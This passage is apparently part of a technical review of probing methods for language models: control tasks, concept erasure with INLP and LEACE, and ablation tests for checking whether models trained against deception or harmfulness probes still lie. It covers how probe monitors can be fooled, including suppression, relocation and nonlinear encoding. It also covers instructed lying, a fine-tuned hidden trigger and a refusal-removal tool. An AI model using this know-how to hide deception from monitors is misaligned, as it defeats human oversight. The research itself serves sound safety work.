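Jayabahu looked for cases of disobedience that could separate lying from being told to lie. Qwen2.5-14B never disobeyed, lying in all 1,490 cases where it was told to. Gemma sometimes disobeyed, so Jayabahu fitted each probe on four of the five instruction wordings and tested it on the fifth. Two of the five tests had enough disobedient answers to judge. At the final layer, the AUROC for actual lying was 0.607 in one and 0.080 in the other. The two tests differed in both their fitting and test wordings, so it is unclear which caused the difference, but an instruction probe evidently cannot be assumed to detect lying.

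### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

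A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about what ELMo had represented, because the probe did nearly as well on random tags.

Controls can also change how two sets of activations compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer made individual words easier to recognise. Training a model might similarly change how easily a probe can memorise, so a control task should be run on both the original and the trained model.

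*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that the random tags in these control tasks make an unnatural comparison. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which also accounts for how much effort the probe needs.

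The control has to match whatever a probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could exploit an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, because some positions had higher success rates than others. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had learned more than position. A similar control for a deception probe might shuffle labels among replies to questions on the same topic.

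Noël applied a control to published probes for whether a model is being tested, keeping the procedure the same but randomly swapping the two sides of each pair of fitting prompts so the resulting direction no longer represented the concept. These meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Each score was the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer, which favours lucky directions. The test prompts were also easy to separate by wording, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993. The appropriate baseline was therefore well above chance.

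In Jayabahu's inferred-bit game, the bit depends on which quantity is larger and on whether the rule asks for the greater or the lesser. Linear probes recovered both facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16 of Gemma, but a linear probe cannot compute the bit from those two facts alone. Probes for the bit scored 0.442 and 0.530 at those layers. Their later success therefore depended on further computation by the model.

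Control tasks do not detect the ambiguity that produced the secret-bit failures. Under Llama's strongest prompt, the fresh probe classified every held-out ally question correctly, which it could not have done by memorising random labels. It would therefore have passed a control task on ally questions, yet it scored 0.080 on rival questions.

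## Projecting out a direction and fitting a new probe to what is left

After training a model against a probe, experimenters have to infer what changed in its activations. If they instead project one direction out of the activations, they know exactly what changed, and they can fit a new probe to measure how much of the concept survived. Most methods for doing this come from fairness research that aimed to remove attributes such as gender from word and text representations.

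### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), partly because adversarial training had left author attributes recoverable in 2018. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept, with weight vector *w*.
2. Replace each activation *h* with *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*. This sets the component along *w* to zero and leaves the rest alone.
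3. Fit a new probe to the altered activations.
4. Repeat until no new linear probe beats guessing the more common class.

After the first projection, the old probe gives every text the same score, *b*, so any new probe that works must use a different direction. Each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones. With two classes, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They ranked words by their position along the direction between "she" and "he", and labelled the 7,500 at each end as female-biased or male-biased. Because a single direction defined the labels, a linear classifier initially had 100% accuracy. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, including that one, reduced accuracy only to 80.7%, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

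### When no linear probe can beat a constant guess

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) requires a deletion to leave the concept "linearly guarded", meaning that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the logistic and hinge losses.

Let *z* be 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, *p* the share of positives, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ the two class means. Belrose and colleagues proved that the concept is linearly guarded exactly when its covariance with every component of the activations is zero. For two classes,

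Cov(*h*, *z*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

so the condition is that the class means are equal.

One direction of the proof assumes that the class means are equal, so any linear score has the same average in both classes. With a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. Assigning every example the common average score therefore gives an average loss no higher than the probe's.

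For the converse, the best constant prediction under the logistic loss is probability *p* for every input. At this constant, where *w* = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is −Cov(*h*, *z*). If the covariance is nonzero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant.

With two classes, the covariance is a single vector, and deleting the difference of means is always enough to guard the concept on the data used to compute it. *Null It Out* used 35 rounds for gender, while *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable linear guarding from one projection along the difference of means. The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many directions carry a concept.

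The difference is larger with more classes. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, and their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

### A worked example

The two-dimensional examples in earlier sections used round clouds, for which the best probe points along the difference of means, and INLP therefore succeeds in one round. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so one round may not be enough.

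Put the positives at (1, 1) and the negatives at (−1, −1), with equal numbers of each. Let the noise have variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. A probe with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) then has an AUROC of

Φ( 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂) / √(2(*w*₁² + 4*w*₂²)) )

The best probe weights each axis by its separation divided by its noise variance. The weights are proportional to (1, 0.25), so the probe relies mainly on the quieter axis, and its AUROC is 0.943.

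| Direction deleted | Class centres afterwards | Fresh probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±(1, 1) | 0.943 |
| Best probe's weights, (1, 0.25) | ±(−0.18, 0.71) | 0.70 |
| Difference of means, (1, 1) | both (0, 0) | 0.5 |

Projecting out the best probe's weights leaves only the perpendicular direction, (−1, 4). The class centres still differ along it, so a fresh probe scores 0.70. INLP would need a second round, which would delete the only remaining dimension. Projecting out the difference of means makes the two centres coincide in one step.

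The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) also brings the centres together, but it changes the activations less. In this example its formula is

*h* − (0.8*h*₁ + 0.2*h*₂)(1, 1)

The term in the first bracket is proportional to the best probe's score and sets how far each point moves along the difference of means. The mean squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for projecting out (1, 1) at right angles. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear method of guarding the concept makes a smaller change.

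The middle row of the table shows why flattening a probe's axis does not remove the concept. The frozen probe now gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, as it would be after removal. But the direction (−1, 4) separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.70 before the projection, and the projection did not change that. By the test described in the first section, this is suppression along one axis.

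The same thing can happen when someone trains a model against a frozen probe, because the gradient of the probe's loss pushes each activation only along *w*. Even if training removed all variation along *w*, the classes could still differ in other directions. Projecting *w* out of the original model's activations and fitting a new probe gives an estimate of how much of the difference would remain. If a fresh probe on the trained model scores about the same as that one, there is no evidence that training did more than remove variation along *w*.

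### Differences within groups

Equal class means are a weaker condition than they may seem. Suppose half the questions in a set are dangerous, and that 80% of replies to the dangerous questions and 20% of replies to the safe ones are harmful. Let *t* be +1 for a dangerous question and −1 for a safe one, and *y* be +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a benign one. Suppose also that one coordinate equals *t* − 0.6*y* after erasure.

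That coordinate averages zero for both harmful and benign replies, so no linear probe beats a constant guess on the whole set under a convex loss. Among the dangerous questions, though, every harmful reply is at 0.4 and every benign one is at 1.6, so a probe fitted to those questions alone would classify their replies perfectly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if an attribute is associated with a task label, no erasure can guard the attribute both overall and within each task group without also destroying the linear signal for the task. They tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in every model the erased attribute remained detectable within groups. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2020, and in some experiments fitted each INLP probe to examples from a single task class.

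Guardedness also concerns loss, not ranking. The coordinate *t* − 0.6*y* has an AUROC of 0.64 on the whole set, even though the class means are equal. As He and colleagues point out, a logistic probe fitted to its optimum would give every example the same score and so have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for erasure. The method guarantees that result, which is not evidence about new data. An experimenter whose fresh probe scores near 0.5 after training should therefore also fit probes within each topic.

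### Codes that no linear probe can find

A model can also keep a concept in a form where both classes have the same mean. Suppose two features each take the value 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they differ (an exclusive-or code). The positives are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negatives are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing.

Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 here, because each class is symmetric about the centre. But the product of the two coordinates is −1 for every positive and 1 for every negative. A nonlinear probe can learn this product, and so can the model's later layers. The bit in Jayabahu's inferred-bit game depended on two facts in the same way.

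The GloVe vectors also kept nonlinear information about gender. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classifiers scored at chance, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted the gender label with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the information has been removed.

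*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure that holds against nonlinear probes as largely an open problem. Simai and colleagues train an encoder to make a representation statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original when told the concept's value. They use independence and accurate reconstruction together to prove guarantees against nonlinear probes. Akbari and colleagues erase the concept gradually and measure how much useful information is lost along the way. They find that less is lost in more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes more separate.

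Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. They also leave open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

### Probes that use correlated features

A fresh probe can also succeed after the concept is gone, if it uses something correlated with the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that probes may rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features would be enough.

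Their lemma starts from conditions that favour the probe. The representation splits cleanly into features caused by the concept and features for some other task, and the concept's own features separate the two classes perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. (On separable data, logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution if training continues indefinitely.)

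The best "clean" probe uses only the concept's own features. If the task features also separate the classes among the few examples nearest that probe's boundary, the maximum-margin probe will give the task features some weight.

Four points are enough to show this. Let *c* be the concept's feature and *t* the task's, with positives at (*c*, *t*) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and negatives at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of *c* classifies every point correctly, with a margin of 1. The sign of *t* is no better than chance over the whole set, but the two points it classifies correctly are the ones nearest the boundary *c* = 0. The maximum-margin probe therefore weights *c* and *t* equally, which puts all four points 1.41 from its boundary.

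If INLP then projects out this probe, every point becomes ((*c* − *t*)/2, (*t* − *c*)/2). A fresh probe still recovers the concept with an AUROC of 0.875, and a task classifier that previously used only *t* now uses (*t* − *c*)/2, so it also depends on the concept.

Projecting out the difference of means would have worked here, because it lies exactly along *c*. If *t* were correlated with the label over the whole set, the difference of means would tilt towards *t*.

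Kumar and colleagues use the lemma to prove that INLP's first projection mixes concept and task features or damages the task features alone, that later projections cannot undo the damage, and that enough of them can destroy the whole representation. For adversarial training, they prove that an encoder which keeps the concept can leave the adversary with the same accuracy as an encoder which removes it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. Under further assumptions, the training loss is lower for the encoder that keeps the concept. This gives a theoretical reason for the failures that the 2018 attackers had exposed.

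Their experiments tested INLP on task classifiers that did not use the concept, so a good method should not have harmed them. The main dataset was MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept is the presence of negation words. Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the task classifier's accuracy to chance. This result undermines amnesic probing, which treats a drop in performance after a deletion as evidence that the model used the concept.

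Stopping INLP early did not help. On a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the task classifier's accuracy began to fall after about seven projections. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the first projection.

Adversarial training reduced the task classifier's reliance on negation in MultiNLI but did not eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on two Twitter datasets. In MultiNLI, the concept probe's accuracy levelled off in line with how often the task and concept labels agreed. Kumar and colleagues note that the probe would still reach that accuracy if the concept were removed perfectly, because the task features alone predict the concept label that well.

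Fresh probes on language models can also rely on correlated features. The harmfulness probes may have relied on the topic of the question. In the invented example with dangerous and safe questions, a probe could classify 80% of replies correctly from the topic alone.

### Whether there is one deception direction

If deception lay along a single direction, an experimenter could monitor it or delete it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Sachin Kumar, 2026) tested whether it does, using Gemma 3 models of four sizes. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Kumar then fitted probes using only the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

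| Components used | 1B, AUROC | 4B, AUROC | 12B, AUROC | 27B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All activations, linear probe | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis and concludes that a one-dimensional probe captures only 60–80% of the signal. Those percentages are the AUROCs. Chance is 0.5, so these probes were between 22% and 61% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

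The conclusion also doesn't follow from the table. The first principal component is chosen without looking at the labels, so there is no reason for it to be the best direction for detecting deception. In the worked example above, it has an AUROC of 0.82, while the best single direction reaches 0.943. The linear probe in the last row of the table is also a single direction, and it is nearly perfect. So one direction is enough to detect deception on this dataset, even though deception is not the main way in which Gemma's activations vary.

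A further test looked for components that stood out in the differences between deceptive and honest activations, and found none. It used random sign flips as a baseline. If each flip reversed a whole difference vector, the test could hardly have found anything, because flipping leaves the spread around zero unchanged, but standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is where a consistent deception direction would show up. The first component was between 0.798 and 1.000 times the baseline in every case, as expected from such a test.

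Probes transfer badly between kinds of deception, which is the better evidence against a universal direction. On MASK, the probe fitted to instructed lies scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 across the four model sizes. Three of these scores are well below chance, so the direction did carry information about the MASK labels, but with the opposite sign. In the two larger models, refitting probes at the layer best suited to the target data did not improve transfer on average.

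These probes may not have measured deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the right answer despite its instructions. At the two sizes Kumar checked, the probe detected these cases as accurately as the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It was probably detecting the instruction, so there is less reason to expect probes for different instructions to transfer.

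Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied INLP to models' arguments for right and wrong answers. Probe accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. They interpret this as evidence of up to a hundred deception directions. But there were only two classes, so deleting the difference of means would have guarded the label on the fitting data in one step. The long decline shows that many probes could detect the label, and that making the first probe's output uninformative would have left more than enough information for a fresh probe to detect it.

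In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used deletion to separate general directions from specialised ones in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested statements covering five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and ethics, as well as sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. Probes fitted to any one of the five kinds worked on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe fitted to all the data did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

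They then ran INLP in two stages. In the first, they fitted each probe to all kinds of truth together, and the first five mutually orthogonal directions were each accurate on every kind. In the second, they projected out four of these general directions and fitted new probes to one kind at a time. These probes remained accurate on their own kind, but their accuracy on the others fell towards chance. The activations therefore contain both general and specialised directions, and the specialised ones can still be read after several of the general ones are removed.

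*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that fitting a probe can select poorly among such directions. The paper fitted probes to role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B, then searched for the principal components that helped most on other kinds of deception. Probes restricted to 8 to 15 of these components, and still fitted only to role-play, performed nearly as well on insider-trading reports and sandbagging as probes fitted to the target data. Keeping only the components that the ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily gave no better transfer than the full probe. Because the search used labels from the target data, it shows that better directions existed but not that an experimenter could have found them in advance.

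These results suggest that experiments training a model against a probe should use several held-out probes, including some orthogonal to the probe in the loss and some for other kinds of deception.

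## Ablation tests of whether behaviour depends on the direction found

To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on the direction a probe reads, experimenters have to change the activations along that direction while the model runs.

### Deleting a component or replacing it with its mean

Let *r* be a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weight vector divided by its own length. Directional ablation replaces each activation *h* with

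*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

INLP uses the same projection, but here the model's later layers take the result as input. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used the term for deleting a direction at every layer and every token. Other experiments intervene at only one layer.

After directional ablation, every text has a component of zero along *r*. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero is not a natural default, because typical activations are often far from it. Their version adds back the component of a reference point *v*₀:

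*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r* + (*r* · *v*₀) *r*

Corrected ablation still gives all texts the same value along *r*, but that value can now be one that normally occurs in the model. The recurrent network Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced strings of digits and word fragments under plain ablation, but coherent text under the corrected version.

If *v*₀ is an average activation, this is mean replacement, and the choice of texts to average affects what the test measures. An average over equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies gives every text a value midway between the two classes. Marshall and colleagues used the average over examples without the behaviour. For deception, that would give every text the value of a typical honest reply, so a drop in lying might come from pushing the model towards honesty.

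*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean replacement deletes information that varies across the chosen texts and keeps what they have in common. An average over deceptive replies alone would therefore leave the typical level of deception in place.

Replacing features with their mean doesn't always do less damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting features to zero in image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. A likely reason is that features in such networks are often exactly zero already. That reason to prefer zero doesn't apply to the residual stream of a language model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a language model's components and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means.

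### Why zeroing fails after a translation

In the translation example from the first section, training moved the class centres from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (−2, 0) and (−4, 0). Before training, the first coordinate averages 0, so zeroing it and replacing it with its mean are the same operation. After training, it averages −3, and the mean squared change to the coordinate is 11 for zeroing and 2 for mean replacement.

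Suppose the later layers have adapted to the shift and in effect add 3 to the first coordinate before using it. The value they use is still 1 for a typical deceptive reply and −1 for a typical honest one, just as before training. If an experimenter zeroes the coordinate, that value becomes 3 for every text, which is further to the deceptive side than a typical deceptive reply. The model might lie more or break down. The experimenter would probably conclude that the model relies on the information along this direction, when the ablation had mainly undone a shift that the later layers were compensating for.

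Replacing the coordinate with −3 avoids this, because the later layers then receive 0, midway between the classes. The mean has to come from the trained model, because the original model's mean is 0 in this example and using it would cause the same error. The same problem would arise in the 2026 harmfulness runs with frozen probes, where the activations as a whole had shifted along the probe's direction.

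### The test after training against a probe

A full test compares the old probe's direction, the fresh probe's direction and a set of random directions:

1. Ablate the old direction in the original model. If its behaviour doesn't change, there is no evidence that it ever relied on this direction, and a null result after training will mean little.
2. Ablate the old direction in the trained model, then separately the fresh one, using the trained model's means.
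3. Ablate the fresh direction in the original model, using the original model's means.
4. Repeat each ablation with random directions.
5. After each ablation, fit another probe to see how much of the concept is left.

The experimenter measures behaviour on deception evaluations that were not used in the training or in fitting either probe. The grader should not use the probe, and should count broken replies separately from honest ones. Scores on ordinary tasks show whether the ablation has done general damage.

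In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, and a probe's direction may carry much more. Random directions that remove about as much variance as the probe's direction are therefore a stricter control than directions drawn without regard to variance. With 19 random directions, a probe's direction that is no different from them would still have the largest effect one time in 20.

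The table shows the ablation effects to expect if the original model used every direction that carried the concept. "None" means an effect no larger than that of ablating a matched random direction.

| What training did | Fresh probe, AUROC | Old direction ablated, trained model | Fresh direction ablated, trained model | Fresh direction ablated, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | High | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes |
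| Removal | About 0.5 | None | None | Uninformative |
| Relocation | High | None | Behaviour changes | None |
| Suppression along one axis | High | None | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes |
| Concept left decodable but unused | High | None | None | Either is possible |

Ablation has the same effect when the concept has been removed as when it is decodable but unused, so telling the two cases apart requires the fresh probe's AUROC. If the model keeps lying after the concept has been removed, it must be relying on something this class of probes cannot detect, such as a nonlinear encoding.

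Ablation, like probing, can distinguish relocation from suppression only in the original model. Even there, the result can mislead if the original model carried the concept along the second axis without using it, and training then made the model depend on it. Ablating the fresh direction in the original model would then have no effect, which looks like relocation, but the fresh probe would still work on that model.

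The table records only that behaviour changes, because a probe does not predict how. A model that loses its representation of deception might tell the truth, lie indiscriminately or answer at random. If training has completely stopped a model from lying, ablation cannot reduce its lying and can only show whether the lying comes back.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict a word. They fitted probes for a property, used INLP to remove the property from BERT's final-layer activations, and passed the edited activations to the part of the model that predicts the word.

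They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to check that losing the property did more damage than losing dimensions alone. The other gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the layer that predicts the word. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

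| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
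| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but isn't used. Probes detected them far better than chance, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Removing part of speech made prediction much worse, and BERT made the expected kind of error, choosing words of the wrong part of speech. It replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Errors that fit the deleted concept are better evidence that the model used it than a fall in accuracy alone, and a deception experiment could look for them too.

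Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, *p* = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with six properties only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare properties, since guessing gets 86.1% for named entities and 11.4% for dependencies. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats guessing raises the correlation with the drop in word prediction to 0.77, which is still not significant. The result for phrase boundaries is much better evidence than the correlation that a property can be decoded without being used.

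Even that result depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing the directions for phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing them from middle layers lowered accuracy more than removing them from other layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry them to the last layer.

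### Damage to correlated features

The main objection to amnesic probing is that deleting a concept may also damage features correlated with it, as Kumar and colleagues found with INLP.

The two controls deal with only part of this. Random directions have no particular relation to the label, so they cannot show whether a correlated feature caused the effect. Giving back the labels is also inconclusive because the model may use them to make up for other information it lost, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, the labels restored word prediction fully for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, where removing 738 directions had clearly deleted other information too.

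Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, responded by keeping the test but replacing INLP. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

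| Method | Syntactic dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In this rerun, INLP did less damage than random deletion for two of the three properties, so those results gave no evidence that BERT used either property. INLP had removed more than 760 directions in each case. The other methods removed at most 45. With those methods, deleting the real property always did more damage than deleting random directions, and the labels restored accuracy more fully.

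This is a good answer to the objection that ablation does indiscriminate damage, but it doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues, because the difference of means can also pick up correlated features. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested only properties that had shown a clear effect in 2020, so they did not retest the phrase-boundary result.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking a removal method on a classifier known to ignore the concept. A rough equivalent for a deception direction would be to ablate it and test the model on a task where honesty is irrelevant, such as arithmetic. If ablation impairs arithmetic as much as lying, the direction carries more than deception.

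Another response is to swap the concept's value instead of deleting the concept, for example by giving deceptive replies the value of honest ones and vice versa. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared several methods and found that all of them had a tradeoff between removing the concept thoroughly and preserving other information. Interventions that swapped the concept's value were more thorough and more reliable than those that deleted the concept.

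Some researchers draw weaker conclusions from ablation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses it to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, and explicitly not to establish that they mediate refusal.

### The refusal-direction test on probe-trained models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports an ablation test of a different direction from the one used in training. The experimenters ran the refusal-removal tool Heretic on their trained models and compared StrongREJECT scores on the 40 ClearHarm requests before and after.

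| Model and training probe | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.30 |
| Mistral, polytope | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.38 |
| Llama, linear | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Llama, polytope | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.38 → 0.36 |

The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct went from 0.09 to 0.76. The models trained with continuously updated probes changed by −0.03 to +0.07, which is within the noise between repeat scorings. Three of the four retrained models rose by 0.18 to 0.22. This is probably a real effect, though much smaller than the one on standard Llama.

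These results show that the safer behaviour of the updated models did not depend much on the refusal directions that the tool deletes. This is unsurprising, because these models rarely refused explicitly and the Llama models started from a copy that had already lost its refusal directions. The frozen-probe models were already harmful before the deletion, so the test provides little information about them.

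The paper does not show whether the models use the harmfulness direction that the probes read. It cites evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and it reports no ablation of the harmfulness direction found by either the original probe or a fresh one. The fresh probes therefore show only that harmfulness is decodable.

The missing test would replace the activations' component along the fresh probe's direction with its mean. Suppose a Llama that changes the subject to recipes when asked about bombs uses this direction to recognise such requests. The replacement should then make it treat harmful and ordinary requests more alike, so that it either complies with more harmful requests or changes the subject in response to more ordinary ones. If neither happened, the fresh probe might be picking up something that the behaviour does not depend on.

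### Training away a triggered behaviour

A forum post, *An experiment on hidden cognition*, describes a related case in which the behaviour disappeared but the information behind it partly survived. The author gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a short user profile and asked it to explain a topic, having fine-tuned it to include the word "surprise" or a variant whenever the profile met a complicated condition. For example, an employed man had to have a doctoral degree, and a woman with a premium account had to have a secure connection.

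The author chose an elaborate trigger so that a probe would be unlikely to predict it very accurately unless the model had computed it. A linear probe on the untrained model reached 74% accuracy, which is plausible because single facts such as gender correlate with the trigger. After 100,000 training examples, the model's behaviour was about 99% accurate and a fresh probe reached 100% from layer 13 onwards.

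The author then trained the model to give normal explanations regardless of the profile. The triggered behaviour was essentially gone after about 200 training examples, but fresh probes still reached about 90%. After 10,000, they averaged about 85% over two runs, which is well above the 74% baseline given 500 test examples per probe.

Fine-tuning therefore removed the behaviour much faster than the information. The fall from 100% is harder to interpret, because the model might still compute part of the condition, or compute all of it in a form that is harder to read. The author calls the experiment "quite uninformative" and says made-up profile features would have given a cleaner baseline, since the model already processes age and gender for other reasons.

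The author did no ablation, so the post does not establish whether the remaining information affected the model's replies. Ablating the direction while the model still showed the triggered behaviour could have established that the behaviour depended on it. Ablating it in the final model would have shown little, because the behaviour was already gone. After the first test, the author could have set the direction in the final model to the value it has when the trigger is active, to see whether the behaviour came back. If it did not, fine-tuning had probably cut the link between the information and the behaviour.

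In a comment, the author describes a quick check on refusals. The model had to find the median of a list of numbers, and one version of the prompt said the answer would help with a harmful plan. The model refused that version, but probes recovered the correct answer about equally well in both. This suggests the model worked out the median even when it refused to give it.

### Why an ablation with no effect can mislead

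Ablating a direction can leave behaviour unchanged even if the model uses the concept, because the model may have another copy of it. Suppose deceptive replies have coordinates (1, 1) along two directions, honest ones have (−1, −1), and the model lies whenever the coordinates add up to more than 0.5. Setting either coordinate to its mean of 0 leaves a deceptive reply with a sum of 1, so the model still lies. It stops only if both are ablated.

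Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation removes. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy. Deletions in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 16.6 to 46.4 points. INLP leaves nonlinear traces, and the experimenters did not alter the special tokens that BERT adds to each text, so later layers could have used either to rebuild the information. Ablating at every layer makes recovery harder but risks more damage to everything else.

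The result of an ablation test can depend on the choice of layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divides Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusal direction into groups of features. At layer 9, ablating the group associated with content safety changed the score for compliance with harmful requests by only 0.05, while ablating a second group changed compliance with another kind of prompt by 0.35. The first group did have effects at later layers, which a test at layer 9 alone would have missed. At layer 31, ablation also changed the wording of the replies, from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous, which a measure that only counted refusals could have missed.

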